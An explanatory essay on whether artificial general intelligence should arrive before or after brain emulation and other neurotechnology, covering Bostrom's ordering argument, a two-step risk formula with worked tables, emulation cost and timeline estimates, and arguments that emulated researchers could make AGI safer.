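# Should AGI come before or after advanced brain science and brain-altering technology?

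## What would it mean to put AGI and brain technology in order?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Advanced brain technology is a looser term that covers detailed knowledge of the human brain, scanners and implants that read brain activity, drugs and devices that change it, ways of making people smarter, and software copies of whole brains. Both could do a great deal of good. Some researchers think that either could also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Philosophers and people who work on AI safety have written most of the small literature on whether the danger depends on which comes first.

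The order might matter because whichever technology comes first would change the world in which the other arrives. Smarter people, or software copies of careful people, might build AGI more safely. An AGI that worked as intended might stop a government from using brain implants to enforce loyalty. But brain research may also teach engineers how to build AGI sooner. Nobody has lived through either transition, so every estimate of these effects is a judgement. People also disagree because they mean different technologies by "brain technology", which is the easiest part of the dispute to clear up.

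### Five kinds of brain technology

*Cause Area: Differential Neurotechnology Development* (Cvitkovic, 2022) defines a neurotechnology as any tool that directly observes or manipulates the state of a nervous system from outside. Antidepressants, MRI scanners and electrodes in the skull all fit that definition. Splitting the field by what people want to do with the brain helps with the question of order.

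*Understanding it* means learning how the brain works, for instance by mapping its neurons and their connections (a map called a connectome). Anyone can use the resulting knowledge for any purpose. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (2015), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a human connectome might speed up AI and push it toward brain-like designs but was unlikely to lead to a software copy of a brain.

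*Reading it* means recording what a particular brain is doing. Cvitkovic imagines using reliable lie detection for AI safety. Companies that control the hardware needed for AGI could sell only to customers who pass a test of their commitment not to build certain risky systems, though a secret police force could use the same technology for repression.

*Altering it* means changing mood, motives, beliefs or behaviour. Doctors badly want to do this because neurological and psychiatric disorders made up about 21% of the global burden of disease in 2019, by Cvitkovic's calculation. The worry is value shift, a change in what people care about. This could happen by accident, for example if a popular treatment that raises empathy left a society too tolerant of antisocial behaviour. It could also be deliberate, as in a re-education camp Cvitkovic imagines that works 99% of the time.

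*Enhancing it* means raising people's ability to think, through genetic selection, drugs, implants or other means. Smarter researchers might find ways to keep AGI safe, and they might also build it sooner. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of that book's arguments, accordingly shows enhancement as both a danger and a way to prepare for danger.

*Emulating a brain* means reproducing a particular one in software. Bostrom sketched the procedure in The Conversation in 2014. Technicians preserve a brain, slice it thinly and image the slices under microscopes. Software traces the connections, adds models of how each type of neuron behaves, and runs the resulting structure on a very large computer. Bostrom expected this to require sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

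An argument about one of these can fail completely for another. For example, the claim that emulations would be safe because they inherit human values has no bearing on mood-altering drugs, and the risk that belief-changing implants would entrench dictators is no reason to stop mapping a connectome. Bostrom takes a different attitude to each. In one chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), he lists "neuropsychological manipulation" among the dangerous technologies of the future and tentatively welcomes cognitive enhancement. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, he thinks emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but that its overall effect is unclear because a second transition, from emulations to AI, would follow.

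Real devices are harder to sort. A brain-computer interface, which links a brain to a machine, can read, alter and enhance the brain at once. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) reports that some well-informed people tell him such interfaces are "obviously" protective, because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others find it equally obvious that they are a threat, because companies or governments could use them to dominate people. A funder also can't simply advance the good kinds alone. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a push toward emulation would advance neuroscience in general, and with it lie detection, manipulation and enhancement.

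### Bostrom's argument about order

Differential technological development is the idea that humanity should care about the order in which it invents things. Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. He started from the premise that bans are unreliable, because someone will probably build any technology that is feasible and worth a lot of money. But people can still influence how fast each technology comes and perhaps in which order. Whether anyone can use that influence well is disputed.

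*Superintelligence* contains a fuller defence. Bostrom considers the conjecture that humanity will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide, so long as research continues. He replies that even if this is true, it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. A vaccine, for example, does much more good if it arrives a year before a pandemic than a year after.

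He then applies this to superintelligence, by which he means an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and molecular nanotechnology (machines that build objects atom by atom). If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces its risks and, if it survives, has very capable help in handling nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces its dangers without that help and then faces the risks of superintelligence anyway, because nanotechnology does little to make AI safe. So there could be a case for developing superintelligence sooner even if it is the most dangerous technology of all.

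Bostrom states only this one-sided case. The general rule behind it is that technology A should precede technology B if A reduces B's risk more than B reduces A's (the formula below makes "more" exact). Ordering AGI and brain technology requires the general rule because each might make the other safer. A superintelligence might well protect people from manipulation, but enhanced researchers or trustworthy emulations might also make AGI safer. Bostrom noticed something similar in 2002, when he allowed one possible exception to putting superintelligence ahead of nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, and copying minds might be the better route to superintelligence.

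Two assumptions behind the argument for building AGI first deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The first is that the AI would be good at protecting people. An AGI that only matched human professionals might do no better than they do against a government with mind-altering tools, so the argument is much stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. Nielsen adds that an AI that helps attackers more than defenders would make the later technology more dangerous. The second assumption is that creating superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. Bostrom himself expects the risk to fall over the decades as researchers learn how to control such a system, so he does not treat the argument about order as a sufficient reason to hurry.

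### State risk and step risk

Whether waiting is dangerous depends on the type of risk. Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. The longer humanity goes without a defence against asteroids, for example, the greater the chance that one hits. A step risk comes from a single transition and ends when the transition is over. His example is a minefield, which is no less deadly when crossed at twice the speed. Creating superintelligence might be a step risk, with the danger depending mostly on how well people had prepared. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* concludes that a state risk gives people some reason to leave the state quickly, while a step risk creates no general presumption for or against delay.

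*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives estimates for this, many of them from the philosopher Toby Ord. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add up to about 0.003% a year. A year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) might lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, some 300 times as much. The second figure is a guess that assumes a 50% risk if superintelligence had appeared in 2022 and steady progress over fifty years. Still, it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds before state risk alone outweighed the benefit of waiting. Other step risks are much larger than state risks. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen man-made dangers combine to roughly 8% this century, close to the 10% he gives for AI.

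Brain technology belongs partly in each class. Switching on the first emulations would be a step. Tools for changing beliefs would create a state, since each year a government holds them without effective safeguards gives it another chance to use them to make its rule permanent. For such tools, the length of the gap before AGI matters as much as the order.

### A two-step formula

The argument about order fits in one line. If two technologies arrive one after the other, humanity has to survive both, so

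total risk = 1 − (1 − risk of the first) × (1 − risk of the second, given the first).

"Given the first" means given that humanity has survived the first transition and has that technology. All the comparisons depend on this term. If neither technology affects the other's risk, the order makes no difference, because the product is the same either way.

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose AGI alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and brain technology alone carries 5%.

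| Order and effect | Risk of the first | Risk of the second | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI first, no effect on brain risk | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| AGI first, cutting brain risk to 1% | 20% | 1% | 20.8% |
| Brain technology first, cutting AGI risk to 15% | 5% | 15% | 19.25% |
| Brain technology first, cutting AGI risk to 18% | 5% | 18% | 22.1% |

Brain technology should come before AGI if it lowers the AGI risk below about 16.6%, which means removing roughly a sixth of that risk. Lowering the risk to 15% would be enough, but if brain technology lowers it only to 18%, AGI should come first.

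Putting AGI first can achieve little in this example, because brain technology carries only a 5% risk. Even if AGI eliminated that risk, the break-even point would move only to 15.8%. Brain technology, if it came first, could reduce AGI's 20% risk. Someone who thinks AGI is by far the greater danger therefore has some reason to want brain technology first, provided that it does make AGI safer.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely enough for the formula to settle which technology should come first. A difference of three percentage points reverses the result in the example, while the estimates of AI risk collected in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* range from 5% to 18%. The formula is still useful for showing what a person must believe to prefer one order over the other.

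The formula also leaves out a good deal, starting with spillover, the progress in AGI that comes from brain research. It assumes that people who try to develop brain technology first will succeed. Bostrom warns of "technology coupling", where work on one technology tends to produce another. A project to emulate brains might instead produce brain-like AGI, which would use principles learned from the brain without copying any particular person. He suspects that this would be a worse kind of AGI than the one engineers would otherwise have built. If such an AGI carried a 25% risk, again an invented figure, then a chance of about one in four that the project ended this way would cancel the whole advantage of brain technology in the table's third row.

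The example also leaves out the effect of delay. Waiting for brain technology gives alignment researchers more years, which might reduce the AGI risk even if the brain technology turned out to be useless. Crediting the whole reduction to brain technology counts the benefit of time as a benefit of order. Rushing AGI so that it comes first would take time away from alignment research, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* identifies this as the main problem with that plan, one that could cancel its benefits. Delay also adds risk when the brain risk is a state risk. If the invented 5% comes from a risk of 0.5% a year over a ten-year gap, a twenty-year gap raises it to about 9.5%. The total for brain technology first then rises to about 23%, and AGI first has the lower total risk.

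Finally, AGI and brain technology might arrive almost together. One technology can make the next safer only if people have time to use it before the next one arrives. Genetically enhanced children have to grow up before they can do research, so if AI advances quickly, they will be too late to help with the first superintelligence.

### Three positions

*Brain technology first* has the most explicit advocates, and they mostly mean emulation or enhancement. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon presented emulation as an unstable stage that might still help people build safe AI. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI. The poll is evidence of little more than what a self-selected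 group believed. *First human upload as AI Nanny* lists several others who have suggested emulated or augmented humans as a limited and safer form of AI, including the economist Robin Hanson and Daniel Eth. Bostrom also belongs in this group, but only on enhancement. In The Conversation, he called it perhaps the most attractive path, even though it would bring machine intelligence sooner.

*AGI first* rests mainly on Bostrom's argument about order, applied to the brain technologies he considers dangerous. It also gets indirect support from people who fear the effects of developing brain technology early. Jack Rafferty argued in 2020 that brain-computer interfaces could make a lasting totalitarian regime significantly more likely, as summarised in EA Forum's *Neurotechnology*. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful,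 but that a project that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would mainly speed up AI. Both objections are reasons to hold back some brain technology, which in practice lets AGI come first, though neither calls for early AGI.

Some people hope to develop AGI and brain technology *together* by merging humans with AI, a mission that Cvitkovic attributes to the brain-implant company Neuralink. In one version, circuitry in living human brains would set the goals while machines did the rest of the thinking. Cvitkovic concedes that most people expect pure AI to outcompete such hybrids in the long run, but thinks the hybrids might be valuable early in AI development, when small differences could decide how things turn out.

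## Which is likely to arrive first if nobody intervenes?

AGI will probably arrive well before anyone can emulate a human brain. As of late 2026, AI companies' targets are years away, while even optimistic emulation researchers expect their work to take decades. The timing is closer for other brain technology, because drugs, scanners and implants improve gradually and some already have millions of users. "If nobody intervenes" here means that funding and regulation continue roughly as they are, with no enforced halt to the development of more capable AI and no crash programme to emulate brains.

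### AGI

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set two goals in October 2025 that he thought plausible: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

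In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI also estimates how often its coding agents can finish research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and much worse at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, but if the odds of success kept multiplying at the same pace, agents would finish about nine in ten tasks of either length by March 2028.

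Even that would fall short of AGI. A working day is short compared with a research project, and people still choose what OpenAI works on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises the company's September data, in which agents rarely did high-level planning. Progress could also slow if computing power runs short or if tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time. OpenAI has commercial reasons to set ambitious dates, and it judged for itself that it had met the first one. Still, it announced the intern on schedule, and an automated AI researcher would help build later AI systems.

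The comparison with emulation needs only a looser forecast. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, the user djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. This is one person's judgement, but most of what follows would hold even if AGI took the full 20 years.

### The two tasks in copying a brain

Djbinder divides emulation into two tasks. One is scanning a particular brain to find which neurons connect to which, how strongly, and through what kind of synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another). The other is learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. Nobody could run a scan without knowing these rules, but the rules alone might produce a working brain that isn't a copy of anyone's.

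*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. By this definition, a chatbot that imitates a particular person is not an early emulation, however convincing it becomes.

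An experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates why a wiring diagram is not enough. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not follow the paths expected from the wiring, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside the synapses.

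### Progress from worm to mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half | Zigzag crawling toward a chemical |
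| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% | Holding position in moving water |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain, partly corrected | About 1 million | Activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 from one probe | A full-size network with estimated wiring |

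The fruit fly is the most encouraging case. Shiu and colleagues took the wiring of more than 127,000 fly neurons and some 50 million synapses, gave every neuron the same simple equation, and marked each connection as exciting or inhibiting. They then fitted one number, a strength shared by all synapses, using existing knowledge of how flies respond to sugar. The model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right with only that number fitted, which suggests that wiring explains most of the behavior of some circuits.

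But those circuits control simple, well-studied behaviour, and the model's neurons are silent at rest, unlike those of a living brain. Schons's essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, which draws on the same research as the survey, points out that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test and that the model does not fly, socialise or learn.

With only 300 neurons, the worm ought to be easier still, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. A single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons. But researchers still lack the data to set the numbers in the equations. Nobody has recorded all of the worm's neurons at once, partly because it swings its head and twists its body faster than tracking software can follow.

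Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The errors shrank steadily as they added data. Extrapolating from that trend, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, about 30 times as many.

The problem is worse in a mouse because light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so. Researchers would have to infer what the deeper neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do. Mapping the wiring doesn't face this barrier, since the tissue is dead and can stay under a microscope as long as necessary. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for the zebrafish.

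Mapping a whole mouse brain may now be feasible. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a map would cost $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes, and would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks that about $100 million and five years might be enough. The difference comes from swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections, from protein tags that give each neuron its own colour, and from better AI for tracing neurons. For 70 million neurons, $100 million is about $1.40 per neuron, some 70 times less than for the zebrafish, so the estimate relies on methods that nobody has yet used at close to this scale. According to djbinder, there was still no mouse connectome in 2026.

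### Scanning a human brain

A human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse's. Djbinder takes it that 20 electron microscopes need four years to image a whole mouse brain finely enough, which is 80 microscope-years. Scaling up gives

80 microscope-years × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

If each machine ran for four years, the project would need about 48,000 of them. Djbinder puts the cost at around $100 billion.

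Even this figure may be too low. Djbinder writes as if a laboratory had completed the mouse scan, but the projects under way in 2025 aimed to scan only 2–3% of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate from one of those projects that scanning a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years. That is 200 to 250 microscope-years, and the same multiplication gives about half a million microscope-years for a human brain.

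Swelling the tissue and imaging it with light microscopes could be much cheaper. The best such system that djbinder describes imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, one microscope covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, far more than with electron microscopes. Other light microscopes already collect images 56 times faster, but they cannot yet resolve fine enough detail. If engineers solve that, the total would drop to about 16,000 microscope-years and the cost to perhaps $4 billion. Most of the saving from a $100 billion scan to a $4 billion one therefore depends on an instrument that does not exist yet.

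The next step is to turn the images into a wiring diagram. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working for a year. Nobody will do this by hand, so human emulation has to wait for software that makes almost no mistakes. AI is quickly getting better at tracing neurons, and to that extent progress toward AGI also brings emulation closer.

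AI helps less with the physical work of preparing and imaging the tissue, where the chemical steps alone take several weeks. The process also destroys the brain, so if the team later discovers that a protein they didn't stain for mattered, they cannot go back and look for it.

### Why a frozen copy could not learn

A brain learns largely by changing its synapses. Some strengthen or weaken over minutes or hours, and over days and weeks new ones form while others disappear. Most attempts at emulation so far leave this out, fixing the strength of every connection at the start and calculating only how signals travel through the network.

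Such a copy might be able to answer a question, because signals would still run along the connections that the scan recorded. But once that activity died away, the network would be exactly as it was before, and the copy would not remember the conversation. Djbinder expects it to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most.

To add learning, researchers need to know how a given type of neuron, in a given state, changes after a given set of inputs. This is hard to observe because the microscopes that can show single synapses work on dead tissue, so researchers get one image of each synapse and can't watch it change over time. Neurons grown in a dish are easier to study but may behave differently from neurons in a living brain. Djbinder estimates that a million measurements on neurons grown in a dish would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements $5–10 billion. Nobody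 knows how many measurements are needed.

The rules may also have to be very accurate. Djbinder notes that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep can noticeably alter mood or memory. Djbinder infers that a copy with slightly wrong rules would make sense at first and then drift from the original person, like somebody on long-term medication. The comparison is only suggestive, because sedatives affect moment-to-moment signalling as well as learning. But if it is roughly right, a copy that passes a short test could still be unfit for months of work.

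### What it would cost to run one

Suppose that someone had both the scan and the rules. Djbinder estimates that running one emulation at the speed of a living brain would take about 20,000 chips of the H100 class, a type that AI companies use in their data centres. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip,

20,000 chips × $2 = $40,000 an hour,

or about $350 million for a year without a break. Djbinder's range is 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

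Memory determines how many chips are needed, since the chips have to hold the state of every synapse. Djbinder puts the synapse data at three to five petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so three petabytes would fill 37,500 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 looks optimistic by Djbinder's own figures, because it assumes that programmers can shrink the data by about half or more. Djbinder wrote the memo with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and describes the appendices, which contain the detailed calculation, as mostly Claude's work.

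The order of magnitude is still probably right. Schons also gives about 20,000 chips for a human brain, though with the simplest possible neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed.

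At $40,000 an hour, an emulation working at human speed would cost 200 times as much as an expert who charges $200. Djbinder thinks it could run up to five times faster, which could bring the ratio down to 40. A government or a large company could afford one emulation but not thousands, and all the AI chips that one forecast expects to exist at the end of 2026 would run only about 2,000.

### Forecasts for the first human emulation

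Schons, quoted by djbinder, gives what he calls an optimistic estimate. If researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a zebrafish larva, the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. The first human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons adds that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, possibly to the end of the century.

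The two writers seem to disagree about what would arrive on that date. Schons says that any proper emulation must model changes in wiring, while Djbinder thinks the estimate covers only a generic human brain with fixed connections. If Djbinder is right, a copy of a particular person that could keep learning would come later still. People who hope that emulations of careful researchers could make AGI safer have that kind of copy in mind.

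An older forecast was less optimistic. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each run randomly drew the level of detail that an emulation needs, a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a date within 30 years for the start of serious scanning research, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would then take. Emulation arrived once computers, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Among the runs where it arrived at all, half had it before 2064 and only 2.4% had it before 2040. The middle half of the arrival dates ran from 2053 to 2080.

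Sandberg warned that the results mostly reflected his own guesses. Using a different dataset on the growth of computing power raised the chance of emulation before 2040 from 2.4% to 10%. The forecast is now more useful as a record of what looked difficult in 2014. Computers were the last requirement to be ready in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Computers have improved a lot since then, and running an emulation for a year at djbinder's price would fit within Sandberg's largest budget, but serious scanning of whole human brains has not begun.

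Sandberg remarks in passing that if computers are the last thing to be ready, people will get plenty of warning, because emulations of smaller animals will already be running. If neuroscience is last, he adds, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after years of little apparent progress. This is the main reason not to treat the late 2040s as a firm earliest date for emulation, although brains would still have to be scanned after a sudden insight.

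### Neurotechnology

Other brain technologies do not have a single arrival date. In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic estimates that earlier inventions took an average of about 30 years to go from first use in people to wide adoption, with a range of 10 to 50 years.

Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve, took about 50 years to go from first attempts to widespread use. Surgeons first tried electrodes for hearing loss in 1957, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the implants for adults in 1984, and surgeons had implanted hundreds of thousands by 2009. Deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes in the brain treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, took about 40 years. Doctors implanted the first systems in the late 1960s, but the FDA halted sales in 1976 pending trial data and did not approve the treatment for all Parkinson's patients until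 2002. About 40,000 people received it within ten years of approval.

Pills can spread much faster than implants. Regulators approved the antidepressant Prozac in 1987, 15 years after chemists first made it, and doctors began prescribing it widely almost at once.

The newer implants that record from many neurons are at a much earlier stage. In 2004 a paralysed man used an array of electrodes in his cortex to control an artificial hand. Thirty years from that date is 2034, and Cvitkovic's range runs from 2014 to 2054. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues counted three people in the trial of Neuralink's N1 implant, all paralysed in all four limbs. Between them they had used it for more than 4,900 hours, mainly to control computers. The number of users has probably grown since, but it would have to grow many thousandfold for the implants to be widely adopted.

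There are some reasons to doubt the 30-year average. Most of the inventions on the list succeeded, so the average is weak evidence of how often promising devices never catch on. Cvitkovic also concedes in *Cause Area* that "adoption" means different things in different cases. And the average describes products that patients want and regulators allow. A government that wanted to use a device on prisoners would need neither patient demand nor regulatory approval, so dangerous uses could come well before popular ones.

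Taken at face value, though, the average puts wide use of these implants in the mid-2030s, within djbinder's most likely period for AGI. The two are about equally likely to arrive first, while drugs that change mood are decades ahead of both.

### How late would AGI have to be?

If the first human emulation arrives on Schons's optimistic date, it will come before AGI only if AGI takes more than 20 years. On Sandberg's median date, AGI would have to take nearly 40. That is possible if AI progress stalls, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 show no sign of a stall.

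More funding could narrow the gap by making emulation arrive sooner, and djbinder accepts that funding on the scale of AI's might do this. Djbinder estimates that emulation probably receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. But a field of 500 people cannot quickly spend a billion dollars well. It would first have to train scientists and build laboratories, which takes years, so djbinder expects almost no benefit from extra money if AGI is less than five years away.

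AI that falls just short of AGI could also speed up brain research. Schons expects large gains in some steps but doubts that they would multiply across the whole process, because so much of it is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. Djbinder thinks that even with AGI's help, the first human emulation would take about six months if everything went well, and more realistically over a year.

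Schons thinks that the first emulations of flies or fish larvae could arrive within years, and a mouse connectome might be ready in the early 2030s if someone paid for it now. So before AGI arrives, AI developers will probably have detailed maps and working models of small brains, which they may be able to learn from, but no human emulation to help keep AGI safe.

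## Would human brain emulations before AGI make AGI safer?

Emulations will probably come after AGI, but if having them first would make AGI much safer, governments might have reason to hold AGI back until emulation is ready. Suppose a laboratory could faithfully copy particular people, including their ability to learn, while AGI was still some years away. The hope is that these copies would build AGI more safely than the people now working on it. The most striking version of this hope needs emulations that run hundreds of times faster than a living brain, and today's hardware could not run them anywhere near that fast.

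### Why copied people might build AGI more carefully

Salamon, presenting joint work with Carl Shulman, argues that it is hard to give an AI suitable goals. A powerful system rearranges the world to fit its goals, and most ways of rearranging it on that scale would kill us. An AI's possible goals also vary far more than animals' goals do, so designing a safe one takes great precision. An emulation of a decent person would already care about other people, because the original did.

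Human behavior is also familiar. Psychologists know a fair amount about how people respond to pressure and temptation, so institutions could prepare before the first emulation existed. Salamon suggests using this knowledge to choose whom to copy and to write rules that make good behavior in the copies' own interest. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) proposes that the first candidates should be informed volunteers of a suitable age, with no brain injury or mental disorder, and without close ties to the project that might make them feel obliged to take part. These criteria rule out some obvious problems but don't test how a candidate would handle power.

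Copying would let a team vet an emulated person in a way no employer can now. The team could start the person many times from the same saved state, put each copy in a different situation and see what it did. If a copy worked well in a narrow role, the team could reuse it in that role. Salamon compares the result to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch any inmate, and admits that the picture is dystopian.

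Other arguments that emulations would make AGI safer depend less on controlling the copies. Emulations might find it easier to cooperate with copies of themselves. They might take a longer view because they need not die of old age, and they might take the risks of the next radical change in technology more seriously because they had already lived through one. These are guesses about the psychology of emulations, which do not exist yet.

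Fast emulations could monitor less humanlike AI systems more closely. They could also do more thinking for each unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over building ever larger systems to see what happens. Salamon cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Because emulations would speed up along with computers, computers would not seem to them to be getting faster, and they would have more time to understand each AI program before somebody built the next.

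### Four thousand years or twenty

Salamon's main example is a race. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. Suppose the leader in a race to AGI has a similar lead, develops emulation first and has enough hardware to run its emulations at 1,000 times human speed. Then it has

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

of thinking time in which to design safety measures before its rival catches up.

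*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder's 2026 memo, puts the maximum at about five times human speed. The same lead is then worth

4 years × 5 = 20 years.

The need to keep thousands of chips in step limits how fast an emulation can run. A detailed simulation advances the brain by 0.1 milliseconds at a time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can begin the next. At normal human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds for each step. Djbinder spreads the brain over 20,000 chips, with about 4.3 million neurons on each, and estimates that a chip needs 11 microseconds to update its neurons. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 microseconds for passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the updates. At 1,000 times, a step would last 0.1 microseconds,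 in which light travels 30 metres, so the machine would also have to be very compact.

This limit applies to a detailed model on today's chips. Specialized hardware might exceed it, and so might a simpler model that behaved the same way. By one estimate that djbinder cites, the brain's useful work needs about a thousandth of the computing power of a detailed simulation. But djbinder doubts that anyone could simplify a model of a person this way and still preserve how their thoughts and beliefs develop over years, which a long research project would depend on. The 4,000 years are possible in principle, but they would require a simplification that nobody has found.

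Twenty extra years would still be valuable. How valuable depends on how many copies the leader can run, and each is very expensive. On the forecast of chip supply that djbinder uses, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations. Over four years at five times human speed, they would do

20 emulations × 20 years = 400 person-years

of work, as much as 100 ordinary researchers would do in the same four years, and the ordinary researchers would cost far less. The emulations' real advantage is continuity, because a single mind could spend 20 years on one problem before the deadline. That might matter a great deal if making AGI safe requires a deep theory that takes one person decades to work out. It matters much less if the work divides easily among many people.

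### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom gives three reasons in *Superintelligence* why emulation might be the safer route to machine intelligence. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains two of them. People could predict what emulations would do with the same empathy and experience they use with one another, and emulations could understand people in the same way. Emulations should also have motives and values similar to those of the people they came from. His third reason is a slower takeoff, in which machines would take longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

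He weighs these benefits against the risks of a second transition, from emulations to AGI. An AI designed from scratch could eventually become more capable than any emulated brain, so humanity would face the dangers of both transitions, one after the other. If AGI came first and went well, it could help manage emulation later, leaving only one very dangerous transition.

The two-step formula shows how much emulation would have to reduce the AGI risk to make up for this. Suppose emulation carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it comes first and none if it comes after a successful AGI. Both figures are invented, and the second is generous to the case for AGI first. The table gives the level to which emulation must reduce the AGI risk to break even.

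| AGI risk without emulation | AGI risk at break-even | Share of AGI risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 10% | 0% | All of it |

Someone who thinks AGI has about a 50% chance of ending in disaster should accept the extra transition to emulations for a modest improvement in AGI safety, but someone who puts the risk at 10% should not accept it at all. This is why *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for people who are pessimistic about other forms of AI, if it makes emulation substantially more likely to come first.

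Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, accepts that there would be a second transition and that it would be the more dangerous of the two. He compares AGI designed from scratch, brain-like AGI and emulation, and agrees with Bostrom that brain-like AGI is the least safe, because it would be as messy as a brain but lack a person's compassion. He draws safety as a J-shaped curve. It falls at first as designs become more like a brain, since messier systems are harder to align, then rises steeply as they approach an exact copy, because the copy would include human values. The curve summarises his judgement and contains no measurements.

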